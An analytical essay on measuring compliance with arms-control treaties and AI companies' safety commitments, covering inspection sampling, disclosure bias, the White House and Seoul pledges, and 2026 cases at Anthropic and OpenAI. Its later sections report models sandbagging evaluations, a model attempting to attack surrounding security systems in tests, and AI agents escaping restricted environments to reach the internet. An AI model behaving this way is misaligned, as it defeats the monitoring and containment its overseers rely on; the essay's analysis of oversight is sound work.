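The calculation for 100 sites works because the inspectors chose them at random. Inspectors often choose sites in other ways, for example by visiting declared sites on a regular schedule or going where intelligence points to a violation. Suppose that 40 of a country's 1,000 sites have violations and *d* is still 0.5. Suppose also that violators keep most illegal activity away from sites on the regular schedule, and that a violation is five times as likely at a site that intelligence identifies as suspect as at an average one.

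| How inspectors choose 100 sites | Sites visited that have violations | Expected detections | Estimated rate after dividing by *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 2 | 4% |
| Regular schedule | 1 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Suspicion | 20 | 10 | 20% |

Only random inspection gives the true rate of 4%. Suspicion-led inspection catches the most violators, so it may well be the best use of a limited budget. However, its results make the country look five times worse than it is. Knowing *d* does not correct this, because *d* applies only to sites that inspectors visit. A researcher would also need to know how likely inspectors were to visit each site, as with the weights for alliances that war rarely tests.

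#### New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, used a mix of these methods. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The host did not know in advance which one they would choose, so hiding extra warheads on any missile was risky.

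Inspectors chose from sites that the other side had declared, and they did not have to choose at random. Their results were good evidence of whether the declarations for those sites were accurate. Each government relied on satellites and other intelligence to detect anything hidden elsewhere.

The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before pausing them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. The treaty and its inspection rights expired on 5 February 2026.

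#### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard agreement, a state declares its material and inspectors compare it with the records. They often use random sampling within a site. If a store holds *N* items, *r* of them are dummies, and inspectors check *n* items chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one dummy is approximately

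$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^r$$

If ten of 1,000 items are dummies, inspectors who check 100 at random have a 65% chance of picking at least one. If they recognise a dummy only half the time, the chance of detection falls to about 40%. Such sampling works well for detecting large diversions from a known store, but it provides no information about material that was never in the store.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material while Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme, partly at a complex they were visiting. The agency then developed the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in states with both this protocol and the standard agreement, but for states with only the standard agreement, its conclusion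 covers only declared material.

The IAEA can also request a special inspection when it suspects that a declaration is incomplete. North Korea refused one in 1993. A refusal is informative, but it doesn't fit in a table of sites inspected and violations found, and leaving refusals out would make the most suspicious states look more compliant.

Unlike New START, the IAEA's system is still in operation, with agreements covering about 190 states, but its access varies widely. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and in July Iran suspended cooperation. In November the agency still could not verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium.

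### When breaking the treaty would pay

A perfect inspection record can be misleading even if inspectors miss nothing. Suppose a government breaks a rule only when its gain exceeds the expected penalty, *d* × *P*, where *d* is the probability of getting caught and *P* is the penalty if caught. If *d* = 0.9 and *P* = 10, the expected penalty is 9. In ordinary years the government would gain only 2 by breaking the rule, so it complies. A second government complies out of principle, whatever the gain. Both pass every inspection in ordinary years, so an observer can't tell them apart, however many inspections they pass. But if a crisis raises the gain to 20, only the first government will break the rule.

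Suppose that about half of the 328 New START inspections took place in Russia and that Russia admitted the inspectors every time. The formula used earlier for an ally with an unbroken record would put the chance of admission next time at 98% or more. But that formula assumes that the next test resembles the previous ones. When Russia refused inspections in 2022, it had invaded Ukraine and was under heavy Western sanctions, and cooperation with the United States had a very different political value. The earlier inspections gave little information about how Russia would act in those conditions.

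The monetary record contains a similar case. In Simmons's data, Singapore complied with Article VIII for 20 years and then imposed restrictions in 1997. Simmons attributes such lapses by countries with otherwise excellent records to the financial crisis of the time. (Several small countries, such as the Bahamas and Antigua, also first appear as violators in 1996, so a change in how the IMF recorded restrictions may explain some of these cases.)

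The informative cases are those in which a government was under pressure to break its commitment, as with rivals that had a motive to attack but held back. Simmons tried to identify this pressure using trade shocks and balance-of-payments problems, and found that signatories with a stronger domestic rule of law were less likely to impose restrictions under similar economic conditions. Researchers could do something similar for arms control by recording, at each inspection, what the government stood to gain from a violation.

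## AI safety promises due from every signatory

An AI company's promise to test its models before release is a standing commitment, and a promise to publish a safety policy by a given month is a dated one. Both kinds come due for every signatory, so estimates of reliability have no error from observing only the signatories whose promises came due.

Most of the promised acts take place inside companies, however, and the companies choose what to publish about them. If they keep a share *q* of their promises and document a share *r* of those they keep, the documented rate is

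$$q\times r$$

Ignoring false claims of good conduct, compliance with AI safety promises looks lower than it is because outsiders miss some of the promises that companies kept. This is the opposite of the bias in arms treaties, where compliance looks too high when inspectors miss violations.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to probe their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report flaws, help people identify AI-generated content, report publicly on capabilities and safety, research social risks, and work on problems such as climate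 change.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only information the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before.

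#### Which average is right

The final version of the study, published in the conference proceedings in October 2025, gives the average score as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results section. The journal's web page still shows an abstract with 52%.

The figure to use is 53.3%, or 256 of 480 points, which corrects a probable misprint in the final paper. The paper gives Adobe's score as 36.7%, but lists it in descending order between a company at 50.0% and one at 43.4%, and the paper's averages for groups that include Adobe are right only if Adobe scored 50%. Without the correction, the individual company scores average 52.5%, which seems to support the lowest figure.

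The average score for the security of model weights also differs between the abstract (17%) and the results (22.9%). This time the abstract is right. With three indicators for each of 16 companies, the maximum is 48 points. Eleven companies scored zero, three scored two points each, and none scored three. If the remaining two had also scored two each, the average would still be only 21%. If they scored one each, the total is 8 out of 48, or 17%.

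These corrections are smaller than the uncertainty in the scoring. Two of the researchers scored every case independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. About half of the final scores were points, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance. The team settled the other 117 cases by discussion. A gap of one indicator, like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore means very little.

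### What a missing document means

A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find sufficient documentation. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company may have kept its other commitments without leaving public evidence.

If we treat every zero as unknown, the worst-case bounds apply, with documentation in place of testing. The average share of indicators fulfilled is between 53.3% and 100%. The range is 83–100% for OpenAI, 13–100% for Apple, and 17–100% for weight security. Because the ranges for OpenAI and Apple overlap, we cannot conclude from the scores that OpenAI kept more of its promises than Apple without a further assumption.

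An assumption about disclosure can narrow these ranges, and a sensible one differs between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Reason a company might publish nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated content | 92% | Little reason; half the companies made no AI audio or images but got the points anyway |
| Sharing information | 53% | What it tells governments and rivals may be confidential |
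| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | Little reason, since a reward works only if people know about it |
| Securing model weights | 17% | Details could help an attacker |

Suppose half of all companies take a certain measure. If 95% of those would publish the fact, a company that publishes nothing has only a 5% chance of having taken it. If only 30% would, the chance is 41%. The score for rewards is therefore probably close to the true rate, while the score for weight security is better read as a minimum. This doesn't excuse all of the silence on security. At least one company met each of the three security indicators using public documents, which suggests that others could disclose more without helping attackers.

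Differences in disclosure can also look like differences in conduct. If two companies each kept 80% of their promises, but one documented 95% of those and the other only half, they would score 76% and 40%. The actual scores show a similar gap, with 74% for members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and 41% for the other signatories. The forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help with voluntary commitments, so its members may be better at keeping promises, documenting that they kept them, or both.

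The July 2023 signatories scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better. If so, the gap reflects screening, and the first group's score is a poor guide to how a more reluctant company would behave after signing.

### What a point means

The lower bound of 53.3% is also less firm than it looks. Eight of the companies made no audio or visual models, so they satisfied the four indicators on AI-generated content without having to do anything. Leaving out those 32 points lowers the average to 224 out of 448, or exactly 50%. (Some zeros are equally unfair to the companies, since several of the signatories that scored nothing on weight security largely do not develop models.)

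Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps when a company did something else that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Excluding leaks and press reports treats companies equally, but it lets each company control the evidence used to score it. The Transformer article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first pledges, cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. Under this exclusion, such a report could not lower OpenAI's score.

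The promises are also loosely worded. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders to report flaws, for example, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Whether an observer counts these promises as kept depends on whether they accept any such programme or expect it to cover the models' main weaknesses. The American promise to "act" in Taiwan's defence was open to interpretation in the same way.

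Some signatories may never have faced a test. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then released, and the September text only to models more powerful than the company's own best. On a strict reading, a company that never built such a model was never tested. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each company's flagship model.

The scores also don't show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow commitment. To measure the change, Wang and colleagues suggest that, about six months after signing, companies publish a report on the steps they took for each commitment.

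### The Seoul deadline

Nobody can publish a document in secret, so a promise to publish something by a fixed date avoids the disclosure problem too. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Signatories had to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France in February 2025, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The law firm Freshfields adds that the framework had to explain at what point the company would consider a risk intolerable and how it would stay below that point. (The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do so, which is a conditional commitment.)

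METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the published frameworks. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed at least eleven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve, with Nvidia added. So 60% of the twenty signatories had published a framework, and eight had not, ten months after the deadline. Most of the twelve had published on time or within a few weeks of the deadline. The March list does not show which companies met the deadline and which missed it by a fortnight.

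This 60% is the honouring rate for AI companies least affected by selective observation so far, because it covers every signatory and a missing framework means the company failed to publish one. It describes these twenty companies without sampling error, but twenty cases are few for predicting what similar companies would do with a similar promise, and Wilson's method gives a range of 39% to 78%.

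Screening makes the rate less impressive. METR notes that several companies had begun publishing such frameworks in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. These companies had already done most of what they promised at Seoul. If there were three such companies, the rate among the other signatories would be 9 out of 17, or 53%. Some later signatories may have known when they signed whether they would have a framework ready. The UK government added organisations to its page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) as late as 7 February 2025, the month of the French summit.

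Publishing a framework is also only part of the promise. A company could publish one with thresholds so vague that no test result would cross them, or with a clause allowing the company to ignore them if competitors were less careful. Both would be included as kept promises in a count of published frameworks, so the share of signatories with an adequate framework is at most 60%. If three of the twelve published frameworks fell short, it would be 45%.

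### Scorecards in 2026

Independent graders have tried to judge quality as well. For the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, experts grade companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using American university letter grades. The evidence can include a company's answers to a survey. According to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, five leading companies first answered this survey for the previous edition.

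eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. These scores became a C+ and two Cs. The letters exaggerate some small differences, since OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed.

In the Future of Life Institute's summary, the best of the nine grades for safety frameworks, the subject of the Seoul promise, was a B−, and five were D or lower. This confirms that a company can have a framework without having a good one. The grades do not give an honouring rate for Seoul, because the index grades companies whether or not they signed.

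The index compares companies with the graders' idea of good practice, not with what each company promised. A company that promised almost nothing could keep its word completely and still get an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, yet these companies took the top four places.

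Disclosure also affects these grades. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and every company got a better grade for that than for existential safety, which covers the most extreme risks. A company can therefore improve its overall score by publishing more about what it already does. Such disclosure is useful to outsiders, but it makes a rise in the score weak evidence of safer conduct. *eWEEK* also notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

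Changes in rank are even harder to interpret, since a company can move up or down because of what others did. Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but the number of companies also grew from eight to nine.

### Promises by governments

Governments also make promises about AI, and these tend to be harder to score. When the Biden administration announced the companies' 2023 commitments, it promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities and to "take decisive action to keep Americans safe". It created no mechanism for checking what the companies did, and a later administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The government's promise is too vague to determine whether it was broken. The companies' commitments, however, remained in place because they were meant to last until regulations covering the same issues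 came into force.

Promises with a date or a specific act are more informative. Several from the autumn of 2026 qualify:

| Promise | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US–China talks on AI, next round | November 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | No date | Still being set up on 10 November |
| US proposal for a federal definition of "super intelligence" | 28 November 2026 | Deadline passed; outcome unconfirmed |
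| US task force report on AI's risks and opportunities | About 1 February 2027 | Not yet due |

#### The November round

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

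On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had been established but the two governments were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 19 November, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

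It is unclear whether officials also held the promised round. The two presidents discussed AI in November, so the promise was kept if any high-level exchange on the subject counts. But "next round" suggests a working meeting of officials, and by that standard the promise cannot yet be scored. The fair treatment is to record it as unknown, as we did for the companies.

Another promise between the same governments is easier to score. After their May summit, Trump and Xi set up a Board of Trade, and officials held its first meeting by video on 13 November. China's commerce ministry announced the meeting six days later, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the two governments usually announce their meetings within a week or so, a long silence about the AI round would be evidence that it did not happen, though weaker evidence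 if they treated AI talks as more sensitive than trade.

#### Harder promises to check

A working incident channel would be more valuable than another meeting. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo explains that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff. Each of these steps can be checked, but announcing that a channel exists would not show that the governments had taken them.

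The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This would be a standing commitment that binds two of the world's most powerful armed forces at once. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Without a text, nobody can say what counts as a major operation or how much human involvement is enough. Outsiders would also rarely be able to observe a violation.

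The United States set its two domestic deadlines around the end of September. An executive order gave officials 60 days to propose a definition, according to Kumari, in *US AI accord*. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that is to report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Both promises are easy to keep, so meeting the deadlines would show that officials can produce documents on time but would be weak evidence that the government would keep a difficult promise to restrict AI.

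The White House has promised even less on legislation. The agreement it signed with AI companies that September states only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", a promise too tentative for any government to break.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

That agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company committed to four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

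| Layer | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models during training and deployment and stop them from hacking other systems | Only what the company publishes |
| An internal team that makes sure the controls work | Whether the company names such a team |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | The auditor's name, its access and any published findings |
| An independent board committee that oversees all of this | Its members and written duties |

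None of the layers has a deadline, so no signatory could be late by early December. The auditors report to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish their findings. A company could therefore keep all four promises or none without any outsider knowing which. This repeats the main weakness of the 2023 commitments. A report from each company six months after signing, as Wang and colleagues recommend, would be due on 29 March 2027 and would make the accord much easier to assess.

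Five of the six signatories, all but xAI, also signed the 2023 commitments. They documented an average of 71% of the indicators in Wang and colleagues' study. This is the closest thing to a track record for the accord, but it covers only what the companies chose to publish about a different and mostly easier set of promises. I would not use it to forecast how many will hire a demanding auditor.

The accord also leaves the choice of auditor and testing method to the companies, although they agreed to meet to develop common standards. Suppose half the companies have strong controls, which always pass an audit, and half have weak controls, which pass 40% of the time with a strict auditor and 90% with a lenient one. A pass from the strict auditor raises the chance that a company's controls are strong from 50% to 71%, while a pass from the lenient one raises it only to 53%. If companies with weak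 controls prefer lenient auditors, a company's choice of auditor is also evidence about its controls, but only if outsiders know how strict each auditor is.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece whose headline mentions the deal's "giant loophole", Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells AI assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the calculation shows why the question matters.

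Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to commit his company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators who work inside a company could see much of the conduct that Wang and colleagues could score only from public documents. This would reduce the disclosure problem if the evaluators can publish without the company's approval, since a company veto would again leave outsiders with a selected record.

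Outsiders could begin to score these two pledges once each company names its evaluators, gives their start date, and describes what they can see and publish. Until then, the pledges should be grouped with the other unknowns. Hiring an evaluator with little access should not count as keeping the pledges.

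## AI safety promises triggered by an event

A promise to stop training a dangerous model takes effect only if such a model appears, whereas a company can name an evaluator at any time. The record of occasions that tested these conditional promises is much shorter than the one for alliances, and the companies have far more control over it.

An attacker triggers a defence pact. The ally may dispute whether the treaty covers the war, but everyone can see the war, and the partner under attack has every reason to demand help. AI companies trigger their own promises by training more capable models. The company often also sets the threshold, tests whether a model has crossed it, interprets the results, and chooses what to publish. It usually made the promise to the public, so it can change the text without a treaty partner's consent.

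In Smith's explanation of broken alliances, attackers look for weak promises to test, which makes the observed honouring rate too low. AI safety promises also have no such challenger. A company that doubts it will keep a promise has a reason to avoid having it tested, and can do so more easily than an ally can, which makes the observed rate too high.

### Control over the test

Companies can avoid having their promises tested by setting thresholds that few models will reach. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A model that succeeded against only a few such systems, or needed occasional help, might not trigger the duties at that level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigned stricter safeguards to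 more capable models in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2026) explains that it left the levels from ASL-4 upwards largely undefined, and nobody can test a promise to install safeguards that the company has not specified.

A careless company can look reliable because its promises are never triggered, much as a state can look reliable by joining treaties that are easy to keep. If a company crosses ten low thresholds and meets its duties eight times, it has two broken promises on its record, while a rival whose thresholds no current model can reach has none.

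Tests can miss a dangerous ability because the testers gave the model poor tools or because the model performed worse than it could, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. They can also take too long. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. When a trigger is missed, the record leaves out a case that would have tested the promise, which raises the observed rate of honouring if the company had no safeguards ready.

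When evaluation results are ambiguous, the number of times a promise is tested depends on how much evidence the company requires that a threshold has been crossed. Suppose evaluators estimate the chance that each of ten models has crossed it at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If the estimates are right, about five have crossed. A company that acts when the chance is at least 10% will act on nine models, including nearly all of those five. If it instead requires a chance above 90%, it will act on only one, and about four crossings will go unrecorded.

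A company may also declare a trigger more readily when it already has the safeguards. Suppose 20 models cross their thresholds, half of them with safeguards ready:

| | Crossed | Declared | Declared and promise kept | Promise kept, declared or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards ready | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Safeguards not ready | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 20 | 12 | 10 | 11 |

An observer who counts only declared triggers finds that the company kept its promise in 10 of 12 cases (83%), but across all 20 cases it did so in 11 (55%).

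Selective publication can bias the observed rate of kept promises in either direction. If companies keep 60% of their promises and publish 90% of the kept ones but half of the broken ones, the observed rate is 73%. But companies may stay silent about a promise they kept, for example because a pause would reveal their plans to competitors, while journalists find out about the failures. If outsiders instead learn of half the kept promises and 80% of the broken ones, the observed rate is 48%. Press inquiries do lead to disclosures. Google disclosed in September a security incident from May 2026, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*.

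### Six promises and their outcomes

Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough to trace several promises from their wording to what the company did.

| Wording in force | Trigger | Judge | Required act | Observed act | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: stricter ASL-3 safeguards for more capable models | A model reaches set capability levels | Anthropic | Put the safeguards in place | Activated them in May 2025, as a precaution | The policy and Anthropic's own report |
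| Anthropic: "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | Scaling outstrips Anthropic's ability to follow its safety procedures | Anthropic | Pause | Dropped the pledge in February 2026, before declaring a trigger | The change of wording, but not how near the trigger was |
| OpenAI: "halt further development" | A model reaches Critical before OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | OpenAI | Halt until the standard exists | Paused some work on Astra and continued the rest | OpenAI's announcements |
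| OpenAI: no release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A model reaches High or Critical | OpenAI | Withhold the model until then | Delayed parts of the release, then released Astra on 3 September 2026 | The released model, but not the internal controls |
| OpenAI: resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" | OpenAI wants to resume | OpenAI | Add safeguards first | Resumed on 1 October 2026 | Very little until 23 October |
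| Anthropic: extend its current training delay if safety work is insufficient | A review in January 2027 | Anthropic | Delay further | Not yet due | Whatever Anthropic announces |

In every row, the company makes the judgement. An outside reviewer could still disagree with several of these judgements, and the wording usually leaves room for that.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original text, in which the ASL system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safety procedures fall behind. This wording is oddly indirect for the document's most important promise, but outside readers did treat it as a promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

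The policy had one clear success before the pledge disappeared. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards even though it could not establish that its models had definitely crossed the thresholds. It says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. If this is right, the promise changed its behaviour. But Anthropic also says it could implement ASL-3 alone and at a reasonable cost, so this is weak evidence of whether it would keep a promise that stopped its main product from improving.

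#### The company's reasons

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic gives three reasons, which reinforce each other. First, evaluations had put its models in a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so an ambiguous warning was unlikely to persuade the government to restrain all AI developers. Third, a company might be unable to implement the safeguards for the higher levels alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model as "currently not possible".

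The company considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. According to Firstpost, the company told *Business Insider* that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

#### The critics

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises by AI companies are worthless. Others had understood the pledge as a commitment to stop even if nobody else did, and for them competition was no excuse, because competition was the pressure the pledge was supposed to withstand.

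Anthropic had not declared that the trigger had occurred, so the usual coding rules count this as a withdrawal, not a violation. But the reasons Anthropic gave suggest that the pledge was becoming more likely to bind. If capabilities keep rising and one company cannot build the next level of safeguards alone, that company will eventually have to pause to keep the pledge. Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels in order to be transparent. A company that had no intention of pausing would have changed it at about the same point, so the timing does not help us distinguish such a company from one that wanted to be transparent.

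#### What replaced it

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. More usefully for outsiders, Anthropic promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with external review in some circumstances.

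A report due every six months is easy to check, so outsiders may learn more about Anthropic under the new policy than under the old one. The honouring rate may also rise, because the promise that would have been hardest to keep is gone. That increase would not show that Anthropic had become more reliable.

Anyone who scores such a policy needs the version that applied at the time. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists versions from September 2023, October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025 before version 3.0, and Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026. The May 2025 version came out in the same month that the ASL-3 safeguards took effect, so an observer should compare it with the March version before concluding that Anthropic met its original standard.

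### OpenAI at the Critical level

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at either level needs adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified the necessary safeguards and security controls.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and let the rest continue.

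OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a wider slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of other Astra workloads.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Four days later it declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and on 3 September its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release.

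#### Did OpenAI halt development?

| Reading of the duty | Result |
|---|---|
| It began on 7 August, and all work on Astra had to stop until a Critical standard existed | Broken, unless OpenAI already had such a standard |
| It began on 7 August, but only for work without adequate controls | Kept, by OpenAI's account |
| It began on 1 September, when OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the threshold | Kept, if the requirements introduced in August count as a Critical standard |

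The 2025 wording of the duty to halt has no exception for work under better controls, which supports the strict reading. But the duty applies to models that have reached Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have reached it. The score therefore depends largely on when OpenAI decides the trigger occurred. In its three announcements from August and 1 September, OpenAI repeatedly refers to the Critical threshold but never mentions the duty to halt.

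The two-week pause doesn't settle the question, because some or all of it may have come before 7 August, in which case it was not a response to the Critical duty. *Path to Astra* places the pause after a security incident in July, and neither post gives exact dates.

The duty is also easier to meet than it sounds, because OpenAI must halt only until it has specified a standard, which a company could do quickly. The separate requirement that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development is more demanding, but again OpenAI judges what is sufficient. The fairest label for this case is "disputed".

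#### Were the safeguards good enough for release?

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also built tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

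These are large improvements, but the duty was to reach a sufficient level of safety, and *Path to Astra* does not state what refusal rate would have been too low, so outsiders cannot tell whether 80% would have delayed the release. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. All of them work for or govern the company that wants to release the model.

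OpenAI announced a possible trigger within a day of reaching its conclusion, even though the evidence was uncertain, and the delays that followed were expensive. A company determined to avoid the test could have waited for firmer results and released the model first. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was evading its framework, but it does not show that the company met every duty in it.

OpenAI also said on 18 August that it would change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the rewrite as a response to the possible Critical capabilities and the July incident. OpenAI described its new approach as broader than the existing framework. It did not withdraw that framework, and still applied it to Astra two weeks later. However, a rewrite that begins when a model is close to the threshold deserves a line-by-line comparison with the old text.

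### The September pause

Around 20 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. The company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped some of these environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then patched software, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring.

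OpenAI seems to have kept this promise as worded, since it added safeguards and said it was confident in them. However, the promise depends on OpenAI's own confidence, so OpenAI would have broken it only by resuming training without adding safeguards or without believing in them. An outsider could perhaps tell if the safeguards were missing, but could hardly tell if OpenAI didn't believe in them.

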